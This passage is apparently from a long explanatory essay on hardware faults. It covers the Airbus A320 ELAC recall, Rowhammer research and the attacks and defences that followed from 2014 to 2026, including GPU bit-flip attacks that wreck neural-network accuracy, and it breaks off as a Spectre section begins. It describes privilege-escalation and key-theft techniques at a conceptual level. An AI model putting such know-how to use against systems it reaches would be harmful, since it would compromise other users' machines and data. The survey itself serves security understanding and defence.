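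On 28 November, Airbus announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls", as Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* reported. European and US regulators issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify the ELACs before affected aircraft could carry passengers again, usually by returning to the previous software version. *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) put the number of affected aircraft at around 6,000. Most needed only a quick update, but about 1,000 older ones needed more work. The US directive covered about 545 aircraft, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. Within days, fewer than 100 of the 6,000 still needed the fix.

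A software update can let more bit flips affect an aircraft's controls, even if particles flip bits in the chip no more often than before. Suppose a program recalculates the elevator command 50 times a second. The next calculation replaces a corrupted command within a fiftieth of a second, so the elevator barely moves. If a newer version carries a value forward from one calculation to the next, a flip in that value can affect every later command until something resets it. The new version might also stop comparing two stored copies of a value, or accept a sudden change that the old version would have rejected as physically impossible.

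Airbus has not publicly explained which of these changes, if any, made the newer version vulnerable. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among safety engineers, reports that Thales, which makes the ELAC, told Reuters that the function in question relied on software it was not responsible for. One contributor was astonished that the developers had got the system right and then made it worse.

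The aviation newsletter Visual Approach soon questioned the solar explanation, noting that there was no intense solar radiation on 30 October. A much stronger solar storm struck between 11 and 13 November, before the recall, and caused no known upsets in A320s. Asianet Newsable reported that radiation experts suspected a cosmic ray from outside the solar system instead.

The quiet Sun is good evidence against a solar storm as the cause, but weak evidence about whether a bit flipped, because cosmic rays from elsewhere in the galaxy arrive all the time. The ATSB puts the flow of neutrons at 40,000 feet at about 300 times that on the ground. The lack of incidents during the November storm is weak evidence too. Suppose the fleet would normally have one such incident every 100 days, and the storm tripled the rate for two days. The expected number of incidents during the storm would be 0.06, so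 there would probably be none whether or not the storm raised the rate.

The NTSB's preliminary report, published in January 2026, does not mention radiation. It records that Airbus had identified "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor". Investigators had examined the ELACs at Thales's plant in France and sent other parts to their manufacturers for testing. The investigation was still open, and no final report appears to have followed by early December 2026. The recall does not settle whether radiation was the cause, because going back to the old software would also remove any ordinary bug introduced in the new version.

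### Bit flip or undiscovered bug?

Bayes' rule shows how much a failed search for bugs should change an investigator's mind. Assume that only two explanations remain, a bit flip and an undiscovered software bug. The odds in favour of a flip are then

Given the evidence, the odds that a bit flip rather than a bug caused a failure are (rate of flips that cause this failure ÷ rate of bugs that cause it) × (probability of the evidence given a flip ÷ probability of the evidence given a bug).

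The manufacturer of the Qantas unit estimated a rate of about one upset (bit flip) per 50,000 hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If one upset in a thousand causes the failure in question, flips cause it at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If an undiscovered bug would cause the same failure at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, then before any investigation a bug is five times as likely as a flip to be the cause.

Suppose the odds that a flip rather than a bug caused the failure start at 1 to 5. Investigators then test the system and review its code, and find nothing. If the cause was a flip, they were certain to find nothing. If it was a bug, suppose testing had a 20% chance of missing it and the review a 30% chance. If these chances are independent, both would miss it 6% of the time. The odds of a flip become (1 ÷ 5) × (1 ÷ 0.06), or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77%.

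But the searches may not be independent, since a bug that appears only in rare circumstances is hard to find by either method. Suppose the review misses 80% of the bugs that testing has missed. Both searches then miss a bug 16% of the time, and the probability of a flip falls to 56%. The assumed rate of bugs matters even more:

| Failures from undiscovered bugs, per hour | Probability of a flip, independent searches | Probability of a flip, overlapping searches |
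|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 97% | 93% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 77% | 56% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 25% | 11% |

Nobody knows the rate of undiscovered bugs, so two reasonable investigators could draw opposite conclusions from the same failed search. The assumption that one flip in a thousand causes the failure is equally uncertain. Lowering that fraction tenfold has the same effect as moving down one row of the table.

Direct evidence of a flip can outweigh these differences. Suppose the error is exactly one power of two, as in Schaerbeek, and only one bug in 20 would produce such an error. This multiplies the odds of a flip by 20 and raises the two probabilities in the bottom row from 25% to 87% and from 11% to 71%. Investigators have published no comparable evidence for the JetBlue flight. They could get some by running the old and new ELAC software on the same hardware in a neutron beam, to see whether only the new version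 turns bit flips into false elevator commands.

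## How Rowhammer corrupts memory a program never touched, 2014 to 2019

Investigators could not reproduce the failures behind the Schaerbeek error or the Qantas dive, but in 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel published a way to flip bits on demand by reading memory. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) describes a short program that read alternately from two rows of a memory module millions of times, bypassing the cache so that the reads reached the DRAM. The program wrote nothing, yet bits changed in other rows.

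The program ran on a whole 2-gigabyte module, filled once with 0s and once with 1s. It flipped 22,871 bits on a computer with an Intel Haswell processor and 59 on one with an AMD processor that accessed memory about half as fast. At the rate in Rauch's chart, about 1% per gigabyte per year, ordinary soft errors would take more than a million years to flip 22,871 bits in that module.

A second version of the program read from only one address and caused no errors, because the chip opens the row once and serves every later read from the amplifiers at the edge of the array. When a program alternates between two rows in the same part of the chip, the chip has to close one before it can open the other. This repeated opening and closing causes the errors, whether the program reads or writes. Rowhammer therefore breaks two rules that programmers take for granted, that a read changes nothing and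 that a write changes only the address written.

### A race against the refresh

Each time a nearby row opens and closes, some DRAM cells leak slightly more charge than usual. A cell's bit flips if the cell loses enough charge to cross the threshold between 1 and 0 before its next refresh, which normally comes within 64 milliseconds. The row being opened and closed, called the aggressor, keeps its own data because opening a row also refreshes it.

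Kim and colleagues opened a row every 55 nanoseconds, close to the fastest rate that DDR3, the memory generation they tested, allows. In each 64-millisecond window, the chip also spends 8,192 × 160 nanoseconds, or about 1.3 milliseconds, on refreshes. The number of openings that fit in the window is therefore

(64 ms − 1.3 ms) ÷ 55 ns ≈ 1.14 million.

The most sensitive module tested in detail had errors after only 139,000 activations of a single row, which take less than 8 milliseconds. Refreshing all rows more often would prevent the errors, but the worst modules would need a refresh every 8.2 milliseconds. Refreshes would then take up 11% to 35% of the memory's time, compared with 1.4% to 4.5% at the normal rate.

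### Tests on 129 modules

Kim and colleagues built memory controllers on eight FPGA boards to control the timing exactly, and put the boards in a chamber heated to 50 °C. They tested 129 modules from three unnamed manufacturers and found errors in 110. Most of the 19 error-free modules were among the oldest. The earliest vulnerable module dated from mid-2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 had errors. For each manufacturer, the number of errors jumped at certain manufacture dates and then declined gradually, as would be expected if each new manufacturing process started out less reliable and improved with adjustment.

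Three modules, each among the worst from its manufacturer, received closer study:

| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B | Manufacturer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest openings that caused a flip | 139,000 | 155,000 | 284,000 |
| Rows with at least one vulnerable cell | 100% | 99.96% | 42% |
| Vulnerable cells that flipped in all ten test runs | 78% | 74% | 73% |
| 64-bit words with two or more vulnerable cells | 184,122 | 13,685 | 42 |

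Unlike errors from particle strikes, Rowhammer flips mostly recur in the same cells, and nearly all occur in the two rows next to the aggressor. Some words contain several vulnerable cells, so SEC-DED codes cannot always correct the flips.

The flips also depend on the stored data. Module A had about 1.3 million errors when neighbouring rows held opposite values, but only 112,000 when all rows held the same value.

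Manufacturers could not find the vulnerable cells by looking for leaky ones. Kim and colleagues left each module without refresh for ten seconds and found about a million cells that lost their data. At most 700 of these were also vulnerable to Rowhammer. Heating the modules by 20 °C, which makes ordinary leakage about four times as fast, changed the number of Rowhammer errors by at most 10%.

### What happens in the silicon

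Kim and colleagues could only suggest mechanisms, because they had not examined the chips' individual transistors. Device physicists later simulated those transistors in detail, but their predictions did not always match real chips. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (July 2026) identifies which mechanisms agree with measurements and which needed correction.

Each row has a control wire, the wordline, whose voltage switches on the row's transistors. In modern DRAM, two cells from adjacent rows share a small island of silicon. The wordline on one side of a victim cell, called the "neighbouring" wordline, controls the other cell on the same island. The wordline on the other side, called the "passing" wordline, only runs past the island. An aggressor row's wordline is the neighbouring one for half the cells in the victim row and the passing one for the other half.

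When the neighbouring wordline switches on, nearby defects in the silicon, called charge traps, capture electrons. When it switches off, the traps release the electrons, and some drift into the victim cell. This lowers the cell's voltage and can turn a 1 into a 0. The electric field of the passing wordline instead pulls electrons out of the victim cell. Not all of them return, so the cell's voltage rises and a 0 can become a 1.

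These two mechanisms are well established for the simplest case, in which only one adjacent row is hammered repeatedly. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* reports that the direction of the flips matched the predicted layout in all but one of the newer DDR4 modules tested. In that module, 99.7% of the flips matched.

Hammering the rows on both sides of a victim takes far fewer openings. For this case, the earlier models predicted that a 1 could become a 0 but that the opposite change would be suppressed, whereas real chips show both. Luo, Yüksel and colleagues had reported such mismatches in *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (2025) after testing 96 DDR4 chips. They suspected that either the methods for working out the chips' layout were unreliable or the models lacked an important mechanism.

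The new simulations suggest that the direction of a flip depends on the position of the trap. A trap near the neighbouring wordline produces only flips from 1 to 0, and one near the passing wordline produces only flips from 0 to 1. In either case, hammering the rows on both sides takes about a quarter as many openings as hammering the row on one side. If the simulations are right, few cells should flip in both directions. In the modules tested, an average of only 1.5% to 6.8% of the affected positions did.

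Earlier models were also wrong about RowPress, a related effect caused by keeping a row open for a long time instead of opening it many times. They predicted that the neighbouring wordline would turn some 0s into 1s, but nobody has observed this in normal operation. Measurements on real transistors showed that, at normal voltages, the predicted current is too weak to overcome the cell's ordinary leakage in the opposite direction.

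Researchers have not settled why, when both sides are hammered, flips from 0 to 1 appear first but flips from 1 to 0 become more numerous as the hammering continues. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* infers that manufacturing leaves more traps near the neighbouring wordline, though nobody has directly compared the two sides. In *A Unified Device-Level Physical Framework for DRAM Read Disturbance* (November 2026), Bai, Luo and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call a working hypothesis. They suggest that the first flips come from rare cells with unusually well-placed traps and most later ones from ordinary cells. In simulations of ordinary cells, the drift from 0 towards 1 slows as the voltage rises, while the drift from 1 towards 0 hardly slows.

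### Refreshing neighbours at random

Kim and colleagues considered seven remedies and preferred probabilistic adjacent row activation (PARA), which does not track which rows are opened often. Whenever a row closes, the memory controller refreshes one of the two neighbouring rows with a small probability. Extra refreshes are therefore rare for a row opened only a few times but almost certain for one opened 100,000 times.

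Each closing refreshes a particular neighbour with probability p/2. If a flip takes N openings, the chance that the neighbour receives no extra refresh during all of them is

(1 − p/2)^N.

With p at 0.001 and N at 100,000, an attacker's chance of success in one refresh window is 0.9995^100,000, or about 1.9 × 10⁻²². A year contains roughly 490 million refresh windows, so an attacker who kept trying all year would have about a 9 in 10¹⁴ chance of success. In simulations with p five times as high, PARA slowed programs by 0.2% on average.

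The protection depends heavily on N, the number of row openings needed to flip a bit, and on p, the chance that each opening triggers an extra refresh. Vittal, Qazi and colleagues (2025) report in *MoPAC* that N fell from about 140,000 in 2014 to 4,800 in 2020. With N at 4,800 and p still at 0.001, each attempt has a 9% chance of escaping a refresh, and more than 200 attempts fit into one refresh window. Restoring the original protection against a single attempt would require p of about 0.02, or one extra refresh for every 48 openings instead of every 1,000.

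PARA also requires the controller to know which rows are physically adjacent. Manufacturers don't usually disclose this, and they replace faulty rows with spares elsewhere on the chip. An alternative is to count how often each row opens, but Kim and colleagues judged this too expensive. *Loaded Dice* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that such counters have since become an optional feature of DDR5 memory.

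### From reliability problem to security problem

Kim and colleagues warned that a malicious program might use Rowhammer to take over a computer. According to the abstract of *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges*, a 2015 talk at the Black Hat conference, most people still considered Rowhammer only a reliability problem, apparently because bit flips that depend on chance seemed impractical to exploit.

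Seaborn and Dullien (2015) presented two working Rowhammer attacks on Google's Project Zero security blog. The first escaped from Native Client, a Google system that let browsers run machine code from untrusted sources. Native Client checked every instruction before running the code, but a later bit flip could turn an approved instruction into a forbidden one. The attack could use 13% of the possible flips in the code it targeted. The check correctly established that the code was safe when Native Client examined it, but Native Client assumed that the code would stay the same.

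Their second attack gave an ordinary program control of a Linux computer. The operating system keeps page tables, which list the parts of physical memory that each program may use. Programs cannot write to these tables, but the tables are stored in the same DRAM as everything else. A bit flip in one entry could point it to one of the attacking program's own page tables. The program could then edit its own permissions and reach all of physical memory. The processor still checked permissions on every access, but it relied on a table that had changed without a write.

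Researchers had already shown in 2003 that random memory errors could help a program escape from a Java virtual machine, software meant to confine it. That attack requires waiting for an error to occur in a useful position. Rowhammer tends to flip the same cells again, so an attacker can look for vulnerable cells in advance and ignore those in useless positions.

Seaborn and Dullien saw bit flips in 15 of the 29 laptops they tested. They cautioned that the sample was not representative and that a laptop without flips might still be vulnerable. They saw none in a few desktop computers with error-correcting memory, but noted that the correction could have hidden them. In *RowHammer*, Mutlu and Kim later called the problem perhaps the first circuit-level failure to cause a practical and widespread security vulnerability.

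### Browsers, phones and neighbouring virtual machines

Google responded by changing Native Client to disallow the processor instruction that Seaborn and Dullien had used to bypass the cache. *RAMBleed*, by Kwong, Genkin and colleagues, reviews the attacks that followed, several of which did not use that instruction. In 2016, researchers flipped bits in page tables from JavaScript, the language of ordinary web pages, so visiting a web page could expose a computer to Rowhammer. JavaScript has no instruction for emptying the cache, but a script can read so much other data that the cache discards what it held.

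Phones seemed harder to attack because their processors could not clear the cache fast enough in this way. Another group used an Android feature that gave apps uncached memory, and gained full control of phones. Two further attacks flipped bits through network requests, so the attacker no longer had to run code on the target.

Cloud computing depends on a stronger kind of separation, because several customers may share one physical machine, each with a virtual machine that appears to have its own memory. To save space, some hosts store identical data from different customers only once. If one customer writes to the shared copy, the host first creates a separate copy for that customer, so the other customer's data stays the same. The host does not detect a Rowhammer bit flip as a write, so it makes no separate copy and the change affects both customers.

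*Exploiting Correcting Codes*, by Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues, describes how an earlier attack used such a flip against RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and RSA is secure only if those primes are hard to find. Changing one bit produces a different number, which has a 12% to 22% chance of being easy to factor. An attacker who factors it can work out a matching private key and pass the victim's authentication check. The mathematics of RSA still protects the original key, but the victim's computer is using the corrupted one in memory.

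### Getting past error correction

*ECCploit* (2018), from VUSec, a security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, recounts that many people still thought high-end servers were safe because they had error-correcting memory. To get past the error correction, an attacker would need to flip three or more bits in one word, in a pattern that the code accepts, and two flips alone would probably crash the machine.

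Cojocar and colleagues worked out the undocumented error-correcting codes used by four server processors, one from AMD and three from Intel. A read that needs a correction takes measurably longer than an ordinary one, so the delay reveals a flipped bit even though the program receives the right value. Their attack, ECCploit, used these delays to locate vulnerable bits one at a time, while the code could still correct each flip. It then set neighbouring data to make several of these bits flip together, in a combination that the code accepted as valid. This violated the code's assumption that errors are independent.

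Error correction made the attack much slower. On one Intel system, Cojocar and colleagues found 265 combinations of bit flips that could get past the error-correcting code. Finding as many usable flips without error correction would have taken at most a minute. With it, the search took six days when they could trace delays to individual words, and eight weeks when they could trace them only to whole rows. After the search, the attack itself took seconds or minutes.

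### Reading data through bit flips

The earlier attacks all changed data that the attacker wasn't allowed to change. RAMBleed, which Kwong and colleagues disclosed in 2019, used bit flips in the attacker's own memory to read another program's memory. Security researchers had considered such flips harmless, since a program can already change its own memory.

RAMBleed exploits the data dependence that Kim and colleagues had measured. Suppose a vulnerable cell belonging to the attacker holds a 1, and the cells directly above and below it hold copies of a secret bit. Hammering tends to flip the attacker's cell if the secret is 0 and leave it unchanged if the secret is 1. The attacker then infers the secret from its own cell, without reading or changing the victim's data.

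Kwong and colleagues tested this against OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. They spent 34 hours finding suitable cells, then read about 4,200 bits of private key material at 0.31 bits per second, which took nearly four hours. Only 82% of the bits were right, but OpenSSH stores an RSA key as several mathematically related numbers, and an algorithm used those relations to resolve the errors and recover the complete key in about three minutes.

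The attack also worked on error-correcting memory, with 73% accuracy, because correcting a flip causes a delay that reveals the flip to the attacker. Checking the victim's data for tampering does not stop RAMBleed, which leaves that data unchanged. Encrypting memory protects the secret because the cells next to the attacker's then hold only encrypted bits.

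## Rowhammer defences and the attacks that defeated them, 2020 to 2026

Encryption hides data from RAMBleed but does not stop bits from flipping. To prevent flips, manufacturers used target row refresh (TRR), a family of schemes in DDR4 memory, the generation after the modules that Kim and colleagues tested. TRR looks for rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Each scheme relies on assumptions about how many rows an attacker will open, when, and which other rows this will disturb. From 2020, researchers repeatedly broke TRR with access patterns that violated one of these assumptions.

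### Too many rows to watch

Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes the usual defence. A few counters track how often programs open a small number of rows. When a count reaches a threshold, the chip gives the rows on either side an extra refresh. Lucian Cojocar and Annie Leong explain in Intel's *Rowhammer: Whose Issue to Mitigate?* (2026) that the chip fits these refreshes into ordinary refresh commands. The rest of the computer needs no changes, but outsiders cannot easily check how well the protection works.

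Each memory chip consists of several banks, and a bank can have only one row open at a time, which limits how many rows an attacker can hammer within one refresh window. In the most sensitive module Kim and colleagues studied, an attacker could open at most eight rows often enough to flip bits in that time, so a handful of counters could have tracked them all.

DDR5 has a shorter window, which allows about 620,000 openings per bank, according to *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026). But some DDR5 memory flips bits after each row beside a victim has been opened about 5,000 times, and more than 120 rows can reach that number in one window. Taneja and Qureshi calculate that, for a threshold of 3,000, a tracker needs 416 entries per bank to catch every dangerous row. The hardware would have to search all 416 entries every time a row opened.

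### Four attacks on DDR4-era memory

*TRRespass* (2020), by Pietro Frigo and colleagues, exploited the shortage of counters by hammering many rows instead of one or two. If a chip can track four rows and an attacker hammers ten, some victim rows get no extra refresh. The team's program found effective patterns by trial and error, without information about a chip's design. It flipped bits in memory from all three major manufacturers, which together supplied over 95% of the market.

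Half-Double, which Google disclosed in 2021, showed that hammering a row can disturb more than its immediate neighbours. It combined many openings of a row two places from the victim with a few openings of the row in between. TRR can contribute to this attack because it responds to the hammering by refreshing the row in between, and each refresh opens that row. The published attack targeted LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and light laptops.

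Blacksmith (2022) exploited another weakness in TRR, which samples rows only at certain moments between refreshes, according to *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025). TRRespass had opened all its rows equally often, including decoys that served only to fill the tracker. Blacksmith opened the real aggressor rows far more often than the decoys and still escaped detection. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Blacksmith flipped bits on a wider range of devices than TRRespass and caused up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

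All these attacks depend on opening rows many times, which TRR measures. RowPress disturbs neighbouring rows by keeping a row open for longer. Haocong Luo and colleagues demonstrated it in *RowPress* (2023) on 164 DDR4 chips from all three major manufacturers. On a real computer with TRR, their program flipped bits where ordinary hammering could not. The effect was worse in newer chips and mostly involved different cells from Rowhammer. The paper describes how to adapt existing defences with little extra overhead, and Taneja and Qureshi think that limiting how long rows stay open is enough.

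### From one DDR5 module to fifteen

Most attacks on TRR had used Intel processors. AMD processors distribute addresses among banks in a more complicated way, so the same programs could not be reused unchanged. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich worked out AMD's layout and timing and published an attack called ZenHammer. It also produced the first publicly reported bit flips in DDR5 on an ordinary computer, though in only one of ten modules. The researchers told SecurityWeek that finding better patterns for DDR5 would take more work. AMD described the underlying weakness as an industry-wide DRAM issue.

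A year later, *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) explained why DDR5 had resisted earlier attacks. Its TRR has fewer blind spots than the DDR4 versions, and they are spread over many refresh intervals, so an attack must stay synchronised with thousands of refreshes. DDR5 memory receives about 8,200 refresh commands in each 32-millisecond window, and a program that misses one will hammer at the wrong moments from then on. The Phoenix attack detects missed refreshes and corrects its timing. It gave an ordinary program full control of a desktop computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds.

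| Attack | Memory tested | Share with bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| *TRRespass*, 2020 | DDR4 modules | 13 of 42 (31%) |
| *TRRespass*, 2020 | Phones | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| ZenHammer, 2024 | DDR4 modules with AMD Zen 2 | 7 of 10 |
| ZenHammer, 2024 | DDR4 modules with AMD Zen 3 | 6 of 10 |
| ZenHammer, 2024 | DDR5 modules | 1 of 10 |
| Phoenix, 2025 | DDR5 modules | 15 of 15 |

These percentages come from different sets of modules, so they do not show a trend in memory quality. All 15 modules in the Phoenix tests came from SK Hynix, because reverse-engineering each manufacturer's TRR takes so much work. A failed attack is also weak evidence that a module is safe. ZenHammer's failure on nine DDR5 modules could mean that they were safe or that nobody had yet found the right pattern, and Phoenix makes the second explanation much more plausible.

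DDR5 chips also contain their own error correction, but Cojocar and Leong note that Phoenix produced visible bit flips anyway.

### Counting every row

Per-row activation counting (PRAC), an optional feature of the DDR5 standard, removes the need to guess which rows are being hammered. Each row has extra cells that store a count of its openings, and the chip adds one each time the row closes. According to *QPRAC* (2025), when a count reaches a set limit, the chip alerts the memory controller, the part of the processor that manages memory. The controller may continue for up to 180 nanoseconds, enough for about three more openings, and must then pause so that the chip can refresh the rows at risk.

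A low enough limit guarantees that a row's neighbours are refreshed before the row has been opened often enough to flip their bits. The guarantee covers every pattern of openings, including undiscovered ones. *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (2024) finds that PRAC can remain secure even if 20 openings are enough to flip a bit.

The guarantee depends on details that the standard leaves to manufacturers. Suppose the limit is 1,000 openings and an attacker brings hundreds of rows to 999 before pushing them over one after another. The chip can handle only a few rows per alert, and the others may accumulate more openings while they wait. The limit must therefore be well below the number of openings that flips a bit, and the chip should handle the rows with the highest counts first. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) identifies the design of the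 queue of waiting rows as critical to security and speed.

Even when no attack is under way, PRAC slows programs down because the chip must update a counter whenever it closes a row. *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware* (2025) reports that closing a row takes 20 nanoseconds longer. Other steps become shorter, so the minimum time between two row openings rises by only 4 nanoseconds, but a program that needs a different row still has to wait for the slower closing. Taneja and Qureshi put the average slowdown at about 8.4%, while *CnC-PRAC* (2025) puts it at up to 10%. The Chronus design keeps the counters in a separate part of the chip, which avoids much of the delay but can use over 10% more energy.

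An attacker can also trigger alerts deliberately to slow down everyone else. According to Woo and colleagues, an alert may require one, two or four refresh commands, each of which stalls a whole memory channel for 350 nanoseconds. Suppose an attacker opens a row every 46 nanoseconds. With a limit of 1,000 openings, triggering an alert takes 46 microseconds, and a single stall adds less than 1% to that time. With a limit of 20, it takes less than a microsecond, and the stalls take up more than a quarter of the total time. PRAC can therefore protect very sensitive memory, but the potential slowdown grows as the limit falls.

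The stalls also create a side channel. They delay every program using the memory channel, so one program can time the delays and learn something about another's memory use. *When Mitigations Backfire* describes such attacks and a defence against them.

PRAC alone does not protect against RowPress, because opening a row adds only one to its count, however long the row stays open. A system with PRAC still needs to limit how long rows stay open.

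### Protecting memory already in use

PRAC requires new chips, and DDR5 computers on the market did not support it when Google published its account of Phoenix. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the Phoenix researchers warned that nobody can update memory already in use, so it will remain vulnerable for years. Any protection for that memory has to come from the processor or the software that configures it.

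The memory controller sends every command to open a row, so it can count openings itself. But Cojocar and Leong explain that it often has no record of which rows are physically adjacent, so it may refresh the next-numbered row instead of the real neighbour. A newer DDR5 command partly solves this by letting the controller specify a suspicious row, and the chip then refreshes the rows around it. The standard does not allow this command and PRAC to be active together.

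Microsoft has put a defence called Sigries in the memory controller of its Azure Cobalt 200 processor. Sigries normally counts row openings with small trackers, which cause no slowdown in ordinary use. If a program opens too many rows for a tracker to follow, Sigries switches that part of the memory to PARA, the random refreshing that Kim and colleagues preferred, and later switches back. Both methods are secure if every row starts with a count of zero. Taneja and Qureshi point out that when Sigries switches back from PARA, a row can already have been opened hundreds of times since its neighbours were last refreshed, but the tracker starts counting from zero.

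Taneja and Qureshi calculate that an attacker who exploited this in many parts of the memory could cause a failure in about a second, compared with 13 years for PARA alone. They did not demonstrate the attack on the processor. They also had to infer the settings of Sigries, which Microsoft did not publish, so the real figure could be quite different.

The simplest defence against Phoenix is to refresh memory more often. SecurityWeek reported that tripling the refresh rate stopped the bit flips on the researchers' computers and slowed programs by 8.4%. AMD released its first updates against the attack for desktop and laptop computers in September 2025.

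In October 2026, new start-up software for AMD's Ryzen desktop processors made a different protection, Mixed Refresh Mode, the default. Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт* ("Security at someone else's expense"), reports that it changes the refresh scheme and uses additional refresh timings. The headline also says that AMD slowed down DDR5, but the article gives no measurement of the slowdown. Antipov warns against applying the 8.4% figure to AMD's mode, which works differently. Manually tuned memory may become unstable after the update. Owners can switch back to the old mode, but they lose the added protection.

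### Rowhammer reaches graphics memory

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large neural networks, have their own memory. This memory is harder to attack because it takes about four times as long to respond, refreshes more often and uses an undocumented layout. GPUHammer, by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, overcame these difficulties by running many threads in parallel. It opened rows nearly 500,000 times per refresh window, about five times as often as a single thread could. On an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, it flipped eight bits in the four banks tested.

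A single bit flip could sharply reduce a neural network's accuracy. Lin and colleagues tested five image-recognition networks that stored their weights, the numbers they learn in training, in a 16-bit format. Five of the bits hold an exponent, which sets the number's scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 usually multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. That weight can then outweigh the others in later calculations. Accuracy fell by 56% to 80%, and in one example the researchers give, it fell from 80% to 0.1%.

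The attack assumed that the attacker and the victim shared a GPU, as some cloud customers do, and that error correction was off. Nvidia responded by advising customers to turn on error correction, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. This was reasonable advice at the time, because the known attacks caused so few bit flips that two almost never fell in the same word. Error correction takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow neural networks by up to 10%.

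GPUThor, which Lin, Qu and colleagues published in August 2026, applied Blacksmith's uneven hammering to GPUs. GPUHammer had caused about 16 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, and GPUThor caused about 114,000 with error correction off. It caused between 73,000 and 378,000 per gigabyte on three related cards, the A4000, A4500 and A5000.

The four banks tested on the A6000 had about 57,000 flips. If these had been scattered at random, roughly 50 of the 16-byte words that the error-correcting code protects would have contained two flips. The actual count was 53, so the flips were close to independent, but they were far too common for the code to handle.

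With error correction on, hammering four banks of the A6000 caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct. It also caused one silent error, in which three bit flips in one word led the error-correcting code to change a fourth bit.

Attackers could also exploit the detected errors. Nvidia's software shuts down every program on the GPU after such an error, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, during which the attacker's program can keep using the corrupted data. In 26 of the 94 cases, the flips were in positions where they could redirect an entry in the GPU's page tables. After that redirection, an ordinary program could take over the host computer in under a millisecond.

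The takeover through detected errors worked only if the host had turned off its IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. The silent error allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. An attacker who only wants disruption can crash the card about once an hour.

The GPUThor paper demonstrates that the attack defeats error correction on one card, the A6000. The researchers rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them turn error correction on, so The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* goes beyond the paper's evidence when it says that the attack defeated error correction on all four. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards the researchers tried or on GPUs with other kinds of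 memory, including the high-bandwidth memory common in AI data centres. A different hammering pattern might still work on those, as ZenHammer and Phoenix showed for DDR5.

According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among research institutions, Nvidia's updated advice of August 2026 is to turn on both error correction and the IOMMU, and not to treat error correction as a complete defence. Lin, Qu and colleagues recommend stronger error-correcting codes and row counting, though nobody has yet measured the overhead of many of these defences on a GPU.

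### Is the contest converging?

There are good reasons to think that defences can protect new memory. The number of openings needed to flip a bit fell from about 140,000 in 2014 to 4,800 in 2020, but the fall was somewhat smaller than it looks, since the earlier figure is for hammering one row and the later one is for each of two rows around a victim. Taneja and Qureshi report that measurements of DDR5 since then have stayed between 5,000 and 12,000. Microsoft's engineers wrote that the industry doesn't expect the number to fall below a few thousand. If that is right, a defence that still works when 20 openings can flip a bit has a margin of more than a hundredfold.

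The threshold alone doesn't show how vulnerable a chip is, because it describes only the weakest cell the testers found. Of the four cards in the GPUThor tests, the A5000 needed the most openings for its first flip, about 15,800, but had by far the most flips. PRAC would protect such a chip as well as any other, because it keeps the number of openings of every row below the threshold. A defence that corrects errors afterwards also depends on how many cells are nearly as weak.

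Older memory will remain a problem for much longer. Taneja and Qureshi note that large data-centre operators have begun to reuse modules from retired servers, so vulnerable DDR5 could stay in service for more than a decade. PRAC is also optional, and its protection depends on how each manufacturer implements it. Cojocar and Leong think Rowhammer is unlikely ever to be completely solved and recommend several layers of protection. One such layer is a cryptographic check that detects changes to stored data, whatever caused them. It therefore needs no model of how an attacker opens rows, but it can't prevent the damage. Google says encryption without such a check offers no valuable defence against Rowhammer.

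Antipov reports that nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack outside a laboratory. Attacks could have gone unnoticed, because a flipped bit usually disappears when the computer restarts, and a successful attack could look like an ordinary crash or an unexplained break-in. Servers that log corrected errors should show a sudden increase during an attack, but the A6000's counter largely stopped after a few thousand errors. Attackers may also have had little reason to use Rowhammer, since it takes detailed knowledge of the target's hardware and sometimes days of preparation. Published tools reduce that effort, and The Next Web reported that GPUThor's code would become public on 15 November 2026.

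## Spectre and Meltdown, 2018 to 2026

Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack published in January 2018, let a program learn data it has no permission to read. The attacker works out the data by timing memory accesses. Unlike Rowhammer, which leaves wrong values in memory, these attacks work on a computer whose registers and memory are all correct. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) and *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) described them, and Google's Project Zero had independently found much of the same.

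### Running ahead and rolling back

A processor that stopped for every read from main memory would waste hundreds of clock cycles each time. Modern processors therefore use out-of-order execution, starting an instruction as soon as its inputs are available, even if earlier instructions are still waiting. The processor holds the results in a buffer and commits them to the program's registers and memory in the original order.

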